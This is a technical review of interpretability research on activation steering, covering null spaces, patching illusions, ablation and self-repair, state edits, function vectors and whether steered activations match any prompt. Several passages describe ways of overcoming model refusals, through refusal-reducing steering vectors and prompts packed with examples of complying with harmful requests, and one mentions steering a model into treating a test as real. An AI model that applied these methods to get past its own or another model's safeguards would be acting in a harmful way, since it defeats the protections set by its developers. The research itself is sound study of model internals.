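In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector. Over ten random choices, the average difference in trait scores was between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations for every model and trait. But the added vector always had a length of 1. If the steering vector is ten units long, this turns it by less than 6°, which we would expect to make little difference whether or not there is a large null space. In a later comparison across topics and genres, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers.

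They also tried a fairer version, in which the added vector was as long as the steering vector, and measured how much the scores of all possible next tokens changed. A vector in the null space would not have changed them at all, but these vectors changed them 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the perpendicular vectors moved the scores only 47–73% as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length did. But a replacement removes one vector's effect and adds another's. If the two effects are unrelated and similar in size, then by Pythagoras' theorem the scores should move √2 times as far as they would from one effect alone. The ratio would then be 71% even if the perpendicular vectors were ordinary. For Qwen, the ratios were between 67% and 73%.

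### How large the null space is

The experiments also do not establish how large the null space is. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and found that the activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 of Qwen's 2,048. They treated the remaining dimensions as the null space. However, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so this method would have counted most of the space as null space whatever its true size. The later layers may also respond strongly to a change in a direction along which ordinary activations hardly vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the null space of J.

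J may have no exact null space. If the output is the full list of token scores, J has one row for each vocabulary entry. Vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries, while activations have a few thousand numbers, so J can have as many independent rows as the activation has numbers. In that case, every nonzero vector has some effect on the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that in practice many directions have only a tiny effect. That may well be true, but v and v + v₀ would then be similar rather than equivalent, and the difference in their effects would grow with the length of v₀.

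The derivation is also only a linear approximation. Suppose the output is

o = h₁ + h₂ + h₃²

and the third number happens to be 0. The Jacobian is then (1, 1, 0), just as in the letter, so (0, 0, 1) is in the null space. Adding 0.1 of it changes the output by only 0.01, but adding 3 of it changes the output by 9. Useful steering often needs a strong push, and the approximation is worst for strong pushes.

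Most of these problems go away if the goal is to control one average score instead of the score of every token, and the average is usually what someone who wants to control a behaviour cares about. For small pushes, the effect of v on that average is αg·v, where g is the average of the single-row Jacobians for the individual prompts. One row leaves a null space of at least d − 1 dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a researcher could therefore add at least 4,095 independent directions without changing the average. This is not very surprising, since one measured number can't determine 4,096 unknown ones. The first half of the fourth premise is therefore true within the linear range, and it doesn't depend on the experiments.

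### Many answers, but not easy to find

Researchers find good steering vectors easily because contrasting examples or training give them roughly the right direction. The first half of the premise doesn't by itself make such vectors easy to find. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the best direction, g, so it would have to be about 64 times as long as the best vector to have the same effect. Adding a vector that long would probably ruin the text before it produced the intended change.

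The closer a vector is to the best direction, the less effect a perpendicular vector of the same length can have. In the letter example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular to each other, but both work because each is 45° from the best direction, (1, 1, 0). Each has 71% of the effect of the best vector of the same length. A vector perpendicular to the best direction, such as (1, −1, 0), has no effect on politeness. Sinii and colleagues tried to train replacements for their maths vectors at layers 14 and 15, requiring them to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither replacement did as well, which is what we would expect from the linear picture if the original training had already found nearly the best direction.

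When Sinii and colleagues trained one steering vector at a time in the Qwen model, average accuracy was between 35% and 40% at 25 of the 28 layers. By the time the effect of an early vector reached a much later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, and the researchers conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. Someone who only wants better answers can train a vector at almost any of these layers without knowing which mechanism it relies on.

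At a single layer, however, different vectors may work in much the same way. Cheng and colleagues compared three refusal vectors in each of two models, one computed as a difference in means and two trained with different objectives. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers then traced which connections between the later components carried each vector's effect. About a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, and the sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%. A set found with one vector also worked for the others, whereas random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

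Much of the difference between the vectors was in numbers that contributed little to their effect. In three models, Cheng and colleagues could set 85–96% of a vector's numbers to zero and keep most of its effect, and the remaining numbers overlapped between vectors more than expected by chance. The study covers only refusal, and they caution that other behaviours may differ. They hope that tracing these connections will help people design vectors that damage the text less, but all three kinds of vector already worked before anyone had traced them.

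## Whether the model relies on what the intervention changes

When a steering vector works, it shows that the model's later layers respond to it, but not whether they depend on anything like it when nobody is steering. Each claim needs its own experiment. An injection test adds a component to the activations to see whether the behaviour responds. A removal test deletes the component to see whether the model's normal behaviour changes.

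Adding to a component can change a model's output even when deleting that component doesn't, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose two components each contribute 2 to a slang score on casual text and 0 on formal text, and the model writes slang whenever the total is above 1. Adding 2 to either component during a formal run produces slang, but deleting either one during a casual run changes nothing because the other still contributes 2. If the model instead writes slang only when both components are active, deleting one during a casual run stops the slang, but adding to one during a formal run does nothing because the other is still inactive.

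*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for a single block of a simplified network. The effect of patching a component depends on how much that component differs between the two runs, while the effect of deleting it depends on what it contributes to the run it is deleted from. Without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other.

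Something similar happens in real models. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) computed directions that separate Chinese from English text. In Qwen 3.5-2B, about 89% of the characters in the unsteered replies were Chinese, and steering towards English at layer 18 reduced this to 0.3%. Steering worked across a broad range of layers. But deleting the direction at an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese close to 89%, and the share fell to 17.6% only when the direction was deleted at the last layer. Later layers may write the deleted component back in, which can't happen when the deletion is at the last layer.

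*From Behavior to Mechanism* deleted a direction that could induce a behaviour the paper calls derailing. Deleting it at all 80 layers of a model reduced the number of derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Deleting a random direction changed the wording of most replies but left the behaviour in place. These results indicate that the model relies on the direction when it derails, although the remaining derailed replies suggest that the direction doesn't account for all of the behaviour.

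### A patch through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can produce the expected behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use. They studied patches that copy only the part of an activation lying along one direction. If v has length 1, copying this part from run A into run B gives

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v.

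Suppose a layer computes two numbers. The first is 1 for informal text and −1 for formal text, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for all ordinary text, but if anything made it positive, the later layers would cause the model to write slang. The model gets its information about tone from somewhere else. Makelov and colleagues call the direction that represents the first number causally disconnected and the direction that represents the second dormant.

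The informal run A then has the activation (1, 0) and the formal run B has (−1, 0). A researcher patches from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2:

1. The readout v·h is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B. The difference, √2, comes entirely from the disconnected number.
2. The patch adds √2 times v to B's activation, which is the same as adding (1, 1).
3. The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The dormant number is now positive, so the model writes slang.

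| Part copied from A into B | B's new activation | Does the model write slang? |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | No |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | No |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | No |
| Part along v | (0, 1) | Yes |

The patch along v works only because it turns a difference in the disconnected number into a change in the dormant one. Researchers can catch this by also copying the whole activation, which the table shows has no effect, even though copying part of it does.

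MLPs have plenty of room for such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in a task where the model must identify who receives something. For example, if a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

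Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it has the intended effect. Their direction in the layer-8 MLP reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, the reduction was 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP activation increased the lead by 8%. They also trained a more effective direction after giving the MLP random weights, so the result depends more on the MLP's position in the network than on what it has learned.

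By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reduced the lead by 140.7%, which put the wrong name ahead. The reduction was still 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads cannot read. Patching the whole activation reduced the lead by 123.6%. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where signals from earlier components cannot bypass the patch.

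They also offer an explanation for why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. In layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has almost the same effect as an intervention along a single direction in the MLP. Removing the disconnected part of that direction made the intervention fail almost completely. An edit can therefore create a new route to the answer in a layer that had no role in recalling the old one.

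### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that activations vary with the inputs and can do so along directions that later layers ignore. A good direction can therefore have a large disconnected part.

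Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used. For an input x, it computes the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The signal seems to pass through the third number, and patching that number from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues split this direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with the remainder alone, the output rose only to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. The test would therefore classify this direction as an illusion, even though it is obviously the correct one.

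However, this result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output rises to 5. The suspicious direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then also passes, because the network has a single output and every direction has the same remainder apart from its length. So the test can't pick out the correct direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP's output has 768 numbers.

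Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The patch in the layer-8 MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the right name's lead can change a lot without changing the answer. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so it may not work for other pairs. These criticisms are fair, especially the last. Makelov and colleagues defend the 46.7% on the grounds that several heads normally contribute to the signal, so we shouldn't expect changing one component to reverse the answer.

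Both sides agree that the geometry is probably common but disagree about what it means. Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels partly depend on how one divides up the network. If we rotate the axes of the tiny network, the suspicious direction takes over the role of the third number. One could also describe the layer-8 MLP as containing two signals about the names that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair.

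A successful patch doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the patched direction. The layer-8 MLP has little influence on which name GPT-2 chooses until a researcher patches it. The same problem arises more easily with steering, because a researcher can add a dormant direction to the activations directly, whereas patching needs a disconnected direction to supply the difference.

### A direction for good and bad outcomes

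In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both injection and removal to study a direction for good and bad outcomes. They also asked whether that label was accurate, borrowing the idea of construct validity from psychological testing. An anxiety questionnaire has construct validity if the evidence favours interpreting its scores as anxiety over plausible alternatives, such as tiredness.

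In their experiment, a language model moves through a maze described in text until an unavoidable wind carries it to a tile that raises or lowers its score by 15 points. In one version of each run, the model receives a message three moves earlier saying which tile it will be. In the other version, it receives no warning. The message gives the model information about the outcome without changing it.

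Li and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between their main model Qwen3-4B's mean activations after good and bad winds. They tested whether this direction measures valence, meaning how good or bad the actual outcome was, by looking for four kinds of validity.

**Convergent validity** requires different ways of conveying the same outcome to give the same readout. After the wind, the researchers told the model how its score had changed, either as a number or in a sentence. A direction computed from runs with numbers separated good outcomes from bad with an AUC of 0.670 on other runs with numbers and 0.648 on runs with sentences, so it kept 87% of its advantage over chance. Directions from the other three models kept at least as much. Directions computed from runs with sentences transferred less well to runs with numbers, keeping 69% of their advantage in Qwen3-4B.

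**Discriminant validity** requires the readout to ignore whatever the interpretation treats as irrelevant. If the direction measures the valence of the outcome, its performance shouldn't depend on how the model learned the outcome, but it did. A direction computed from announced runs had an AUC of 0.830 on other announced runs and only 0.580 on unannounced ones, even though the model received the same numerical report in both. On unannounced runs, the direction kept 24% of its advantage over chance, compared with 30–55% in the other models.

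Li and colleagues also edited transcripts in which the model never received a report of its score. Swapping the announcements between good and bad runs slightly reversed the difference in readout, even after the wind had blown. Swapping the landing reports reduced the difference by only 18%. The comparison is a little unfair because the landing report gave only coordinates, and the next line still stated the true location.

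**Nomological validity** requires the readout to relate to other quantities as the interpretation predicts. If the direction tracks value, the difference in the readout between good and bad outcomes should grow as an announced outcome approaches. It grew in three models but shrank in Gemma-3-4B. The readout should also help predict how many points the model will collect in the rest of the run. In Qwen3-4B, it contributed only 3–4% of the variance explained by the full set of predictors, well below the 10% criterion the researchers had set.

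**Causal validity** requires the model's choices to depend on the direction as well as respond to steering along it. For the injection test, Li and colleagues measured how far a bad announcement normally moves the activations along the direction, then added that amount in runs without an announcement. This changed 3.8% of the model's actions, while eight random directions of the same length each changed at most 1%. At six times the natural amount, the direction changed about half of all actions and random directions changed 3–4%, so steering worked by the usual standards.

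A real bad announcement changed about 41% of actions, and a good one about 24%. An injection of natural size had less than a tenth of the bad announcement's effect. For the removal test, the researchers deleted the direction in announced runs and counted how often the model chose different actions in the good and bad versions. It did so 30.3% of the time with the deletion and 31.3% without it. The deletion changed 8.2% of individual actions, but the two versions still differed almost as much as before. Deleting similar directions at three layers weakened the announcement's effect by 1.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

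### The same direction after training

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on mazes with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. After this training, deleting the directions at three layers weakened the announcement's effect by 19.3%, and the readout's contribution to predicting future points rose to 30–38%. Yet an injection of natural size changed only 1.0% of actions, down from 3.8%, partly because the trained model varied its choices less. The model had come to depend more on the direction, but anyone judging by injection alone would have concluded that the direction had become less important.

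The readout still depended on how the model had learned of the outcome. A direction computed from announced runs kept 40% of its advantage on unannounced ones, better than 24% but far from full transfer. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction is related to value and useful for steering, but does not measure valence independently of the outcome's history. The direction could still fit an account of valence in which expectations are part of the state. If it were used to monitor a model's welfare, the same outcome could produce different readings depending on what the model had been told beforehand.

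The before-and-after comparison comes from one training run. A second run with different settings changed the direction less, and the effect of removing the direction in that run is unknown. The 19.3% is also a share of a smaller total, because announcements affected the model only about half as much after training as before. But the absolute effect of removing the direction was still about five times as large as before training.

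The removal tests on the original model have a more serious limitation. The researchers deleted the direction only at the token where the model chooses its move, and at no more than three layers. The announcement was still in the text, so the model could use attention to retrieve the same information again from earlier tokens. "Almost intact" therefore means that the model doesn't depend much on this direction at that token and those layers.

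### When removal misses a real dependence

Deleting one direction often leaves the same information readable from others. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. It then deletes all of those directions together while the model runs. In one comparison, the transformer Pythia lost 71% of its above-chance performance, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, lost 89%. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of less than 3%. This control is essential because, in another task, random deletions alone caused Pythia to lose up to 42%. In a task involving parity (whether a number is odd or even), deleting all 23 directions the probes found did not reduce the model's performance. That is much better evidence that a model doesn't use a readable signal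 than the same result from deleting a single direction would be.

Other components may also make up for a deletion. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers delete one layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation after deleting single heads in several model families. For example, a head might directly add 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, yet deleting it might lower that score by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. The compensation they measured was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling step before the model's output. Deleting a head tends to shorten the final activation, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

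Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on in response to a deletion. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict, and many later components opposed those neurons all the time. When the researchers gradually weakened the main neurons' signal, the opposition weakened roughly in proportion. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads they could reach on the task with names also opposed the signal. Most of the evidence comes from true/false verdicts. On either account, the drop after a deletion understates the deleted component's direct contribution.

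The replacement value matters too. As with the formality score, zero needn't be neutral, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is an arbitrary value for the model. If a neuron is at 10 for true statements and 6 for false ones, setting it to 0 moves it four times as far from the midpoint as a false statement would. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, this gives the model a large dose of "false" rather than removing the signal. Researchers can instead use the neuron's average or its value from another input, but the dose still varies between prompts.

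Researchers can look for a backup by repeating the original search after the deletion. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the connections it had identified as handling animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. It found no strong, compact replacement, but notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

### What it takes to call a direction the model's own

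Suppose a researcher has shown that steering along a direction makes replies more polite, and wants to call that direction "the model's politeness". To justify the name, the researcher needs both the tests on new texts that Joshi and colleagues ask for and evidence about what changes the readout when nobody is steering. Li and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes should affect the readout and which shouldn't. Otherwise, the researcher can easily redefine "politeness" to fit whatever the direction turns out to track.

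Natural variation along the direction also has to affect the model's behaviour. If a courteous request normally makes the reply more courteous, setting the direction to a neutral value should weaken that effect, and doing the same with random directions should not. The researcher should compare the size of the reduction with the full effect of the courteous request, because a direction can do better than random ones and still account for only a small part of that effect. If the evidence comes from patching along a direction inside an MLP, the patching effect should also remain after the researcher removes the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output.

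A clear result from such a removal test is good evidence that the model relies on the direction. A null result is harder to interpret. Before concluding that the model doesn't use the direction, the researcher should delete it at several layers and tokens, check whether a new probe can still read politeness, and look for components that compensate for the deletion. If the courteous request still has its effect after these checks, the researcher can say that steering along the direction makes replies more polite, but shouldn't call the direction the model's politeness.

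## Changing the answer and changing what the model computes from

Suppose a model works out 3 + 5 + 4 in steps and has a running total of 8 when it reaches the 4. A researcher edits its activations, and the model answers 13 instead of 12. This may be a state edit, which replaces an intermediate value that later steps use. In that case, the edit changed the running total from 8 to 9, and the model then added 4 as usual. It may instead be an answer edit, which left the running total at 8 and just made "13" a more likely output.

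The answer 13 fits both explanations, but they make different predictions if the researcher changes the next instruction:

| Next instruction | No edit | Running total changed from 8 to 9 | Output pushed towards 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Double it | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Subtract 2 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

Either edit works if the goal is just to make the model output 13, but only the state edit shows that the model's next step depends on the edited value.

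### Editing a value before the model uses it

Some language models write numbers one digit at a time, which makes it possible to edit the digit they are about to write separately from the digits that follow. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma4-12B in *Beyond the Readout*, using additions and subtractions with results up to 99. At layer 43 of 48, just before the model began its answer, they found 22 directions that largely controlled the result. Nine of these lined up with the output vectors for the ten digits, so the model's output step could read them directly. The other 13 were perpendicular to those vectors. When the researchers copied the values along only the nine directions from a run with a different answer, the model wrote that answer's first digit with a probability of 94.7%, compared with 14.0% when they copied only the other 13.

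They then took the nine from a run whose answer was, say, 52 and the 13 from a run whose answer was 57. The model still wrote 5 first, but once it had the 5, its top choice for the second digit was 7 in 77.6% of such cases. The 13 directions therefore hold information about the result that the model uses one step later. This doesn't show that the model would calculate with the edited number, because it only had to write the remaining digit.

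*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) reports an experiment in which the model had to do more with the edited value. Qwen2.5-7B completed the sentence "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which requires identifying a country it never writes down. Shalev Merin replaced the part of the activation that represents the country with the corresponding part from a city in another country. Making this replacement at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, the country was still readable in 92–100% of cases, but replacing it there never changed the answer. A stricter test would also change the question, for example by asking for the country's currency, as the table above changes the next instruction.

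The timing of an intervention also matters in models that reason in activations instead of text. In one test in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), swapping an intermediate value at the start of the reasoning produced the answer that followed from the new value in 90.1% of cases, but the same swap at the last positions never produced that answer.

Running totals are harder to identify. Shalev Merin gave Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, word problems such as one where Maya has some stickers, gets some more and then uses a few. The answer is a + b − c, so a + b is a natural intermediate value. While the model was writing the answer, a probe could read the last digit of a + b more accurately than it could have from copies of a and b alone. But editing this value changed the answer as predicted in only about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random edit.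 The model may never have computed a + b as a separate step, since any state that contains both the answer and c also determines a + b.

### A state that the next move acts on

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task in which they could vary the next operation. The model follows a series of moves around a two-by-two grid while tracking a hidden bit. The position doesn't depend on the order of the moves, but the hidden bit does, so the model has to update it move by move. The task had two versions with different rules for the hidden bit, taken from the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the position and the hidden bit after every move.

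They then edited the activation at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit:

h′ = h + P(μ_flipped − μ_actual).

Here μ_actual is the average activation for the current position and bit, μ_flipped is the average for the same position with the opposite bit, and P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. The researchers call the part of the activation in this subspace a register. The text still showed the original bit, so the model's notes and activations contained different values.

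They tested cases where the original bit and the flipped bit lead to different next bits. The model produced the next bit that follows from the flipped value in 80% of cases in Q₈ and 91% in D₈. Edits to random subspaces of the same size, or to directions outside the register, produced that bit in about 2% of cases.

An answer edit that makes one particular next bit more likely could also produce this result. To rule this out, the researchers kept the edited state fixed and swapped the next move for one that should produce the opposite bit. The model's prediction matched the bit for the move it was given more often than the bit for the other move, by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈. If the edit had only favoured one bit, the prediction would have been the same for both moves.

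In another control, they copied in an activation from a run where the flipped bit had really occurred but a different next bit had followed. If the copied activation had carried the next answer, the model would have repeated the next bit from that run. It did so in only 20% of cases in Q₈ and 10% in D₈, and otherwise applied the current move to the copied state. The main results also held in Mistral-7B, where the next bit followed from the edited value in 93–94% of cases.

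This is about as clear as evidence for a state edit gets, but the setting was favourable because the model had already written the hidden bit as text and had been trained to work from that text. Editing the activation at that token is a little like changing a number in someone's notes that they will use in the next line. The same edit had no systematic effect on the original model or on one trained only to give final answers. Shih and colleagues attribute the difference to training on running states, which seems right. But the other two models may not have been able to compute each written bit from the last, in which case even changing the text would not have helped.

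### Vectors that make a model perform a task

A steering vector can also change which operation a model performs, instead of the value it operates on. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found vectors that do this. They gave GPT-J prompts with ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. To find the attention heads that carry information about the task, they shuffled the example answers and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. The function vector for that task is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads that best restored the right answer.

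Adding the vector to the last token at layer 9 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8% when the examples were shuffled, and from 5.5% to 57.5% when there were no examples. The antonym vector produces a different word for each input, so it doesn't just push the model towards one answer. It also stops working when researchers add it in late layers, which suggests that the model still has to process it.

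A function vector that produces the intended answer does not necessarily recreate the activation the model has when it has worked out the task from real examples. Shih and colleagues tested this with a function vector for the hidden-bit task. It produced the intended next bit in 64% of cases, but only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the register, so most of the vector was doing something other than writing to the register directly.

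They then turned to ordinary language tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English words into Spanish. They gave both models prompts with shuffled examples and edited the activation at the last token. As a reference, they copied in the activations from a prompt with correct examples at the chosen layer and every later one. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of that reference, measured by how much the right answer gained relative to a wrong one.

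| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations copied in at all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Natural activation copied in at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at the strength that worked best | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Another task's function vector, same length as the effective one | 67% | −3% |
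| Random vector, same length as the effective one | 18% | −32% |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The natural change is the difference between the activations for correct and shuffled examples at that layer. Vectors of the natural size did almost nothing. The longer vectors' effect was specific to the task in Llama but not in Qwen, where a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the one for the past tense.

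These results show that steering can work without recreating the model's natural activation where the researcher adds the vector. They are much weaker evidence about whether the vector resembles a task state the model has somewhere else. The heads whose outputs make up the vectors are in layers 16–18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the researchers added the vectors after layers 7 and 8. At that point, the model may not yet have brought the information about the task to the last token. If so, copying the natural activation would do little, and the natural change would be small. The vector might supply something the model normally adds later, and at much greater strength.

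The strength setting explains much of the difference in size. Shih and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. Unmultiplied, the vectors would have been only about 5 and 2.6 times as long as the natural change. The copied activation also had to compete with the shuffled examples, which later attention heads could still read at the earlier tokens.

Other experiments suggest that the choice of layer and token matters a great deal. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a similar transplant into prompts without examples. At suitable layers, a single averaged activation let the model do a knowledge task about as well as real examples did, but the method failed on a categorisation task. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors work mainly when researchers extract them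 at a few key tokens, such as the colon before an answer.

Shih and colleagues also added each vector and subtracted it again some layers later. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, so the model had not quickly converted it into another lasting state. But this doesn't rule out a task state either, because if a model stored its task state in the residual stream until a late layer read it, subtracting that state earlier would also erase its effect.

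The researchers acknowledge that they tested one steering method on two combinations of model and task, with one layer and one token position for each. They chose these combinations because steering worked well on them. Their experiments don't show how often steering vectors in general resemble natural activations.

### How prompts change activations

A prompt can often produce the same behaviour as a steering vector, so we can compare how each changes the activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) generated responses with an instruction in the prompt, for example to be sycophantic. They then ran the model on the same responses without the instruction and calculated the difference in activations. The difference was large at some tokens and very small at others, whereas standard steering adds the same vector at every token.

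They then trained a steering method to imitate the prompt by choosing a different strength for each token. This method beat existing ones on three benchmarks, especially when the text also had to be coherent. So staying closer to natural activations can improve control, but it isn't always necessary. For some traits, training the method to reproduce the prompted text worked better than training it to match the activations.

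The route between two natural activations can matter too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along a curved surface fitted to natural activations moved the model's answers through an orderly sequence, while steering in a straight line produced output patterns far from those the model normally gives.

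### Whether any prompt matches a steered activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's natural activation. Let r be the activation to which a researcher adds the vector v, and let r′ be the natural activation for any prompt. The two match exactly if

g = |r′ − (r + v)|² = 0.

All three quantities depend on the model's weights, including v if it is a difference in means, so g is a function of the weights. For common types of transformer, g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has only finitely many roots, so a randomly chosen number is almost surely not a root.

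It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights for which g isn't zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct such settings. Random initial weights then have zero probability of producing a match, and Mishra and colleagues rely on earlier work to argue that this remains true after ordinary training. Because we can number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probability of a match with any of them is still zero. A researcher could choose v to force a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

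But this argument applies to almost any change, however small. The natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so an arbitrary shift will nearly always miss them all. The theorem would still hold for a steering vector a billion times shorter, even though the model would write exactly the same text as without it. The register edit would almost certainly not match any prompt either, yet the model computed from the edited value as the task required. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a harmless shift or a clean state edit from a vector 77 times the natural size.

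The argument also assumes infinitely precise numbers. On a real computer, an activation of 2,048 16-bit numbers can take at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, there are 2³⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of them must share exactly the same activation at a given layer and position. Counting prompts therefore doesn't show that it is impossible for a prompt to match a steered activation. It also doesn't guarantee that a prompt exists for any particular steered activation, let alone for a whole sequence of them.

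It is more useful to know how far a steered activation is from natural ones and whether later layers respond to it the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches and the effects of limited precision for future work, but their experiments provide some evidence about distance. They steered three small models with vectors that reduced refusals or induced an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. Starting at the first position, a search algorithm then tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one whose activation matched. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. This is unsurprising because a model has only as many natural activations at the first position as there are tokens in its vocabulary.

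The search didn't find a match. When the researchers chose the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, sometimes with small errors, and that prompt produced the ordinary, unsteered response. The steered activations were therefore still closest to those of the original prompt, even though the model behaved very differently. We can't predict the model's behavior from distance alone, because a shift in one direction can affect it far more than an equally large shift in another.

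They also tried prompts that began with up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often complied with a new harmful request, but its activations were further from the steered ones than without any examples. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector overcome refusal by different mechanisms. That may be right, but a long series of examples also changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the measured distance includes those changes. A better test would compare only the parts of the activations that affect whether the model refuses.

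This experiment bears on the proposal in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) that examples and steering both work by changing how strongly a model believes in some underlying concept. Mishra and colleagues reply that examples and steering are not equivalent inside the model. Both claims could be true, because two different activations can have the same effect on a belief, just as different vectors can have the same effect on politeness.

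### From steered to unaided behaviour

If a model normally refuses a request but complies when a researcher steers it, we learn that its weights can produce compliance from some activation, but not whether any prompt would lead it to comply. The theorem doesn't rule out such a prompt, because a prompt can produce the same behaviour through different activations. In the experiment with 64 examples, the model did comply without steering. Researchers need to test a model with prompts to find out what it will do without steering, although failing to find a prompt that works is only weak evidence that none exists.

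A state edit supports a more specific prediction. Flipping the hidden bit shows what the model will do next whenever the bit has that value, including in runs where the model computed it by mistake. We can expect the prediction to hold in unedited runs if the value also occurs in them and the edit is no larger than the natural difference between values. The edit doesn't show how often the value will occur. For example, an auditor who steers a model into treating a test as real would also need evidence that the model reaches a similar state in real use.

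## How to judge control

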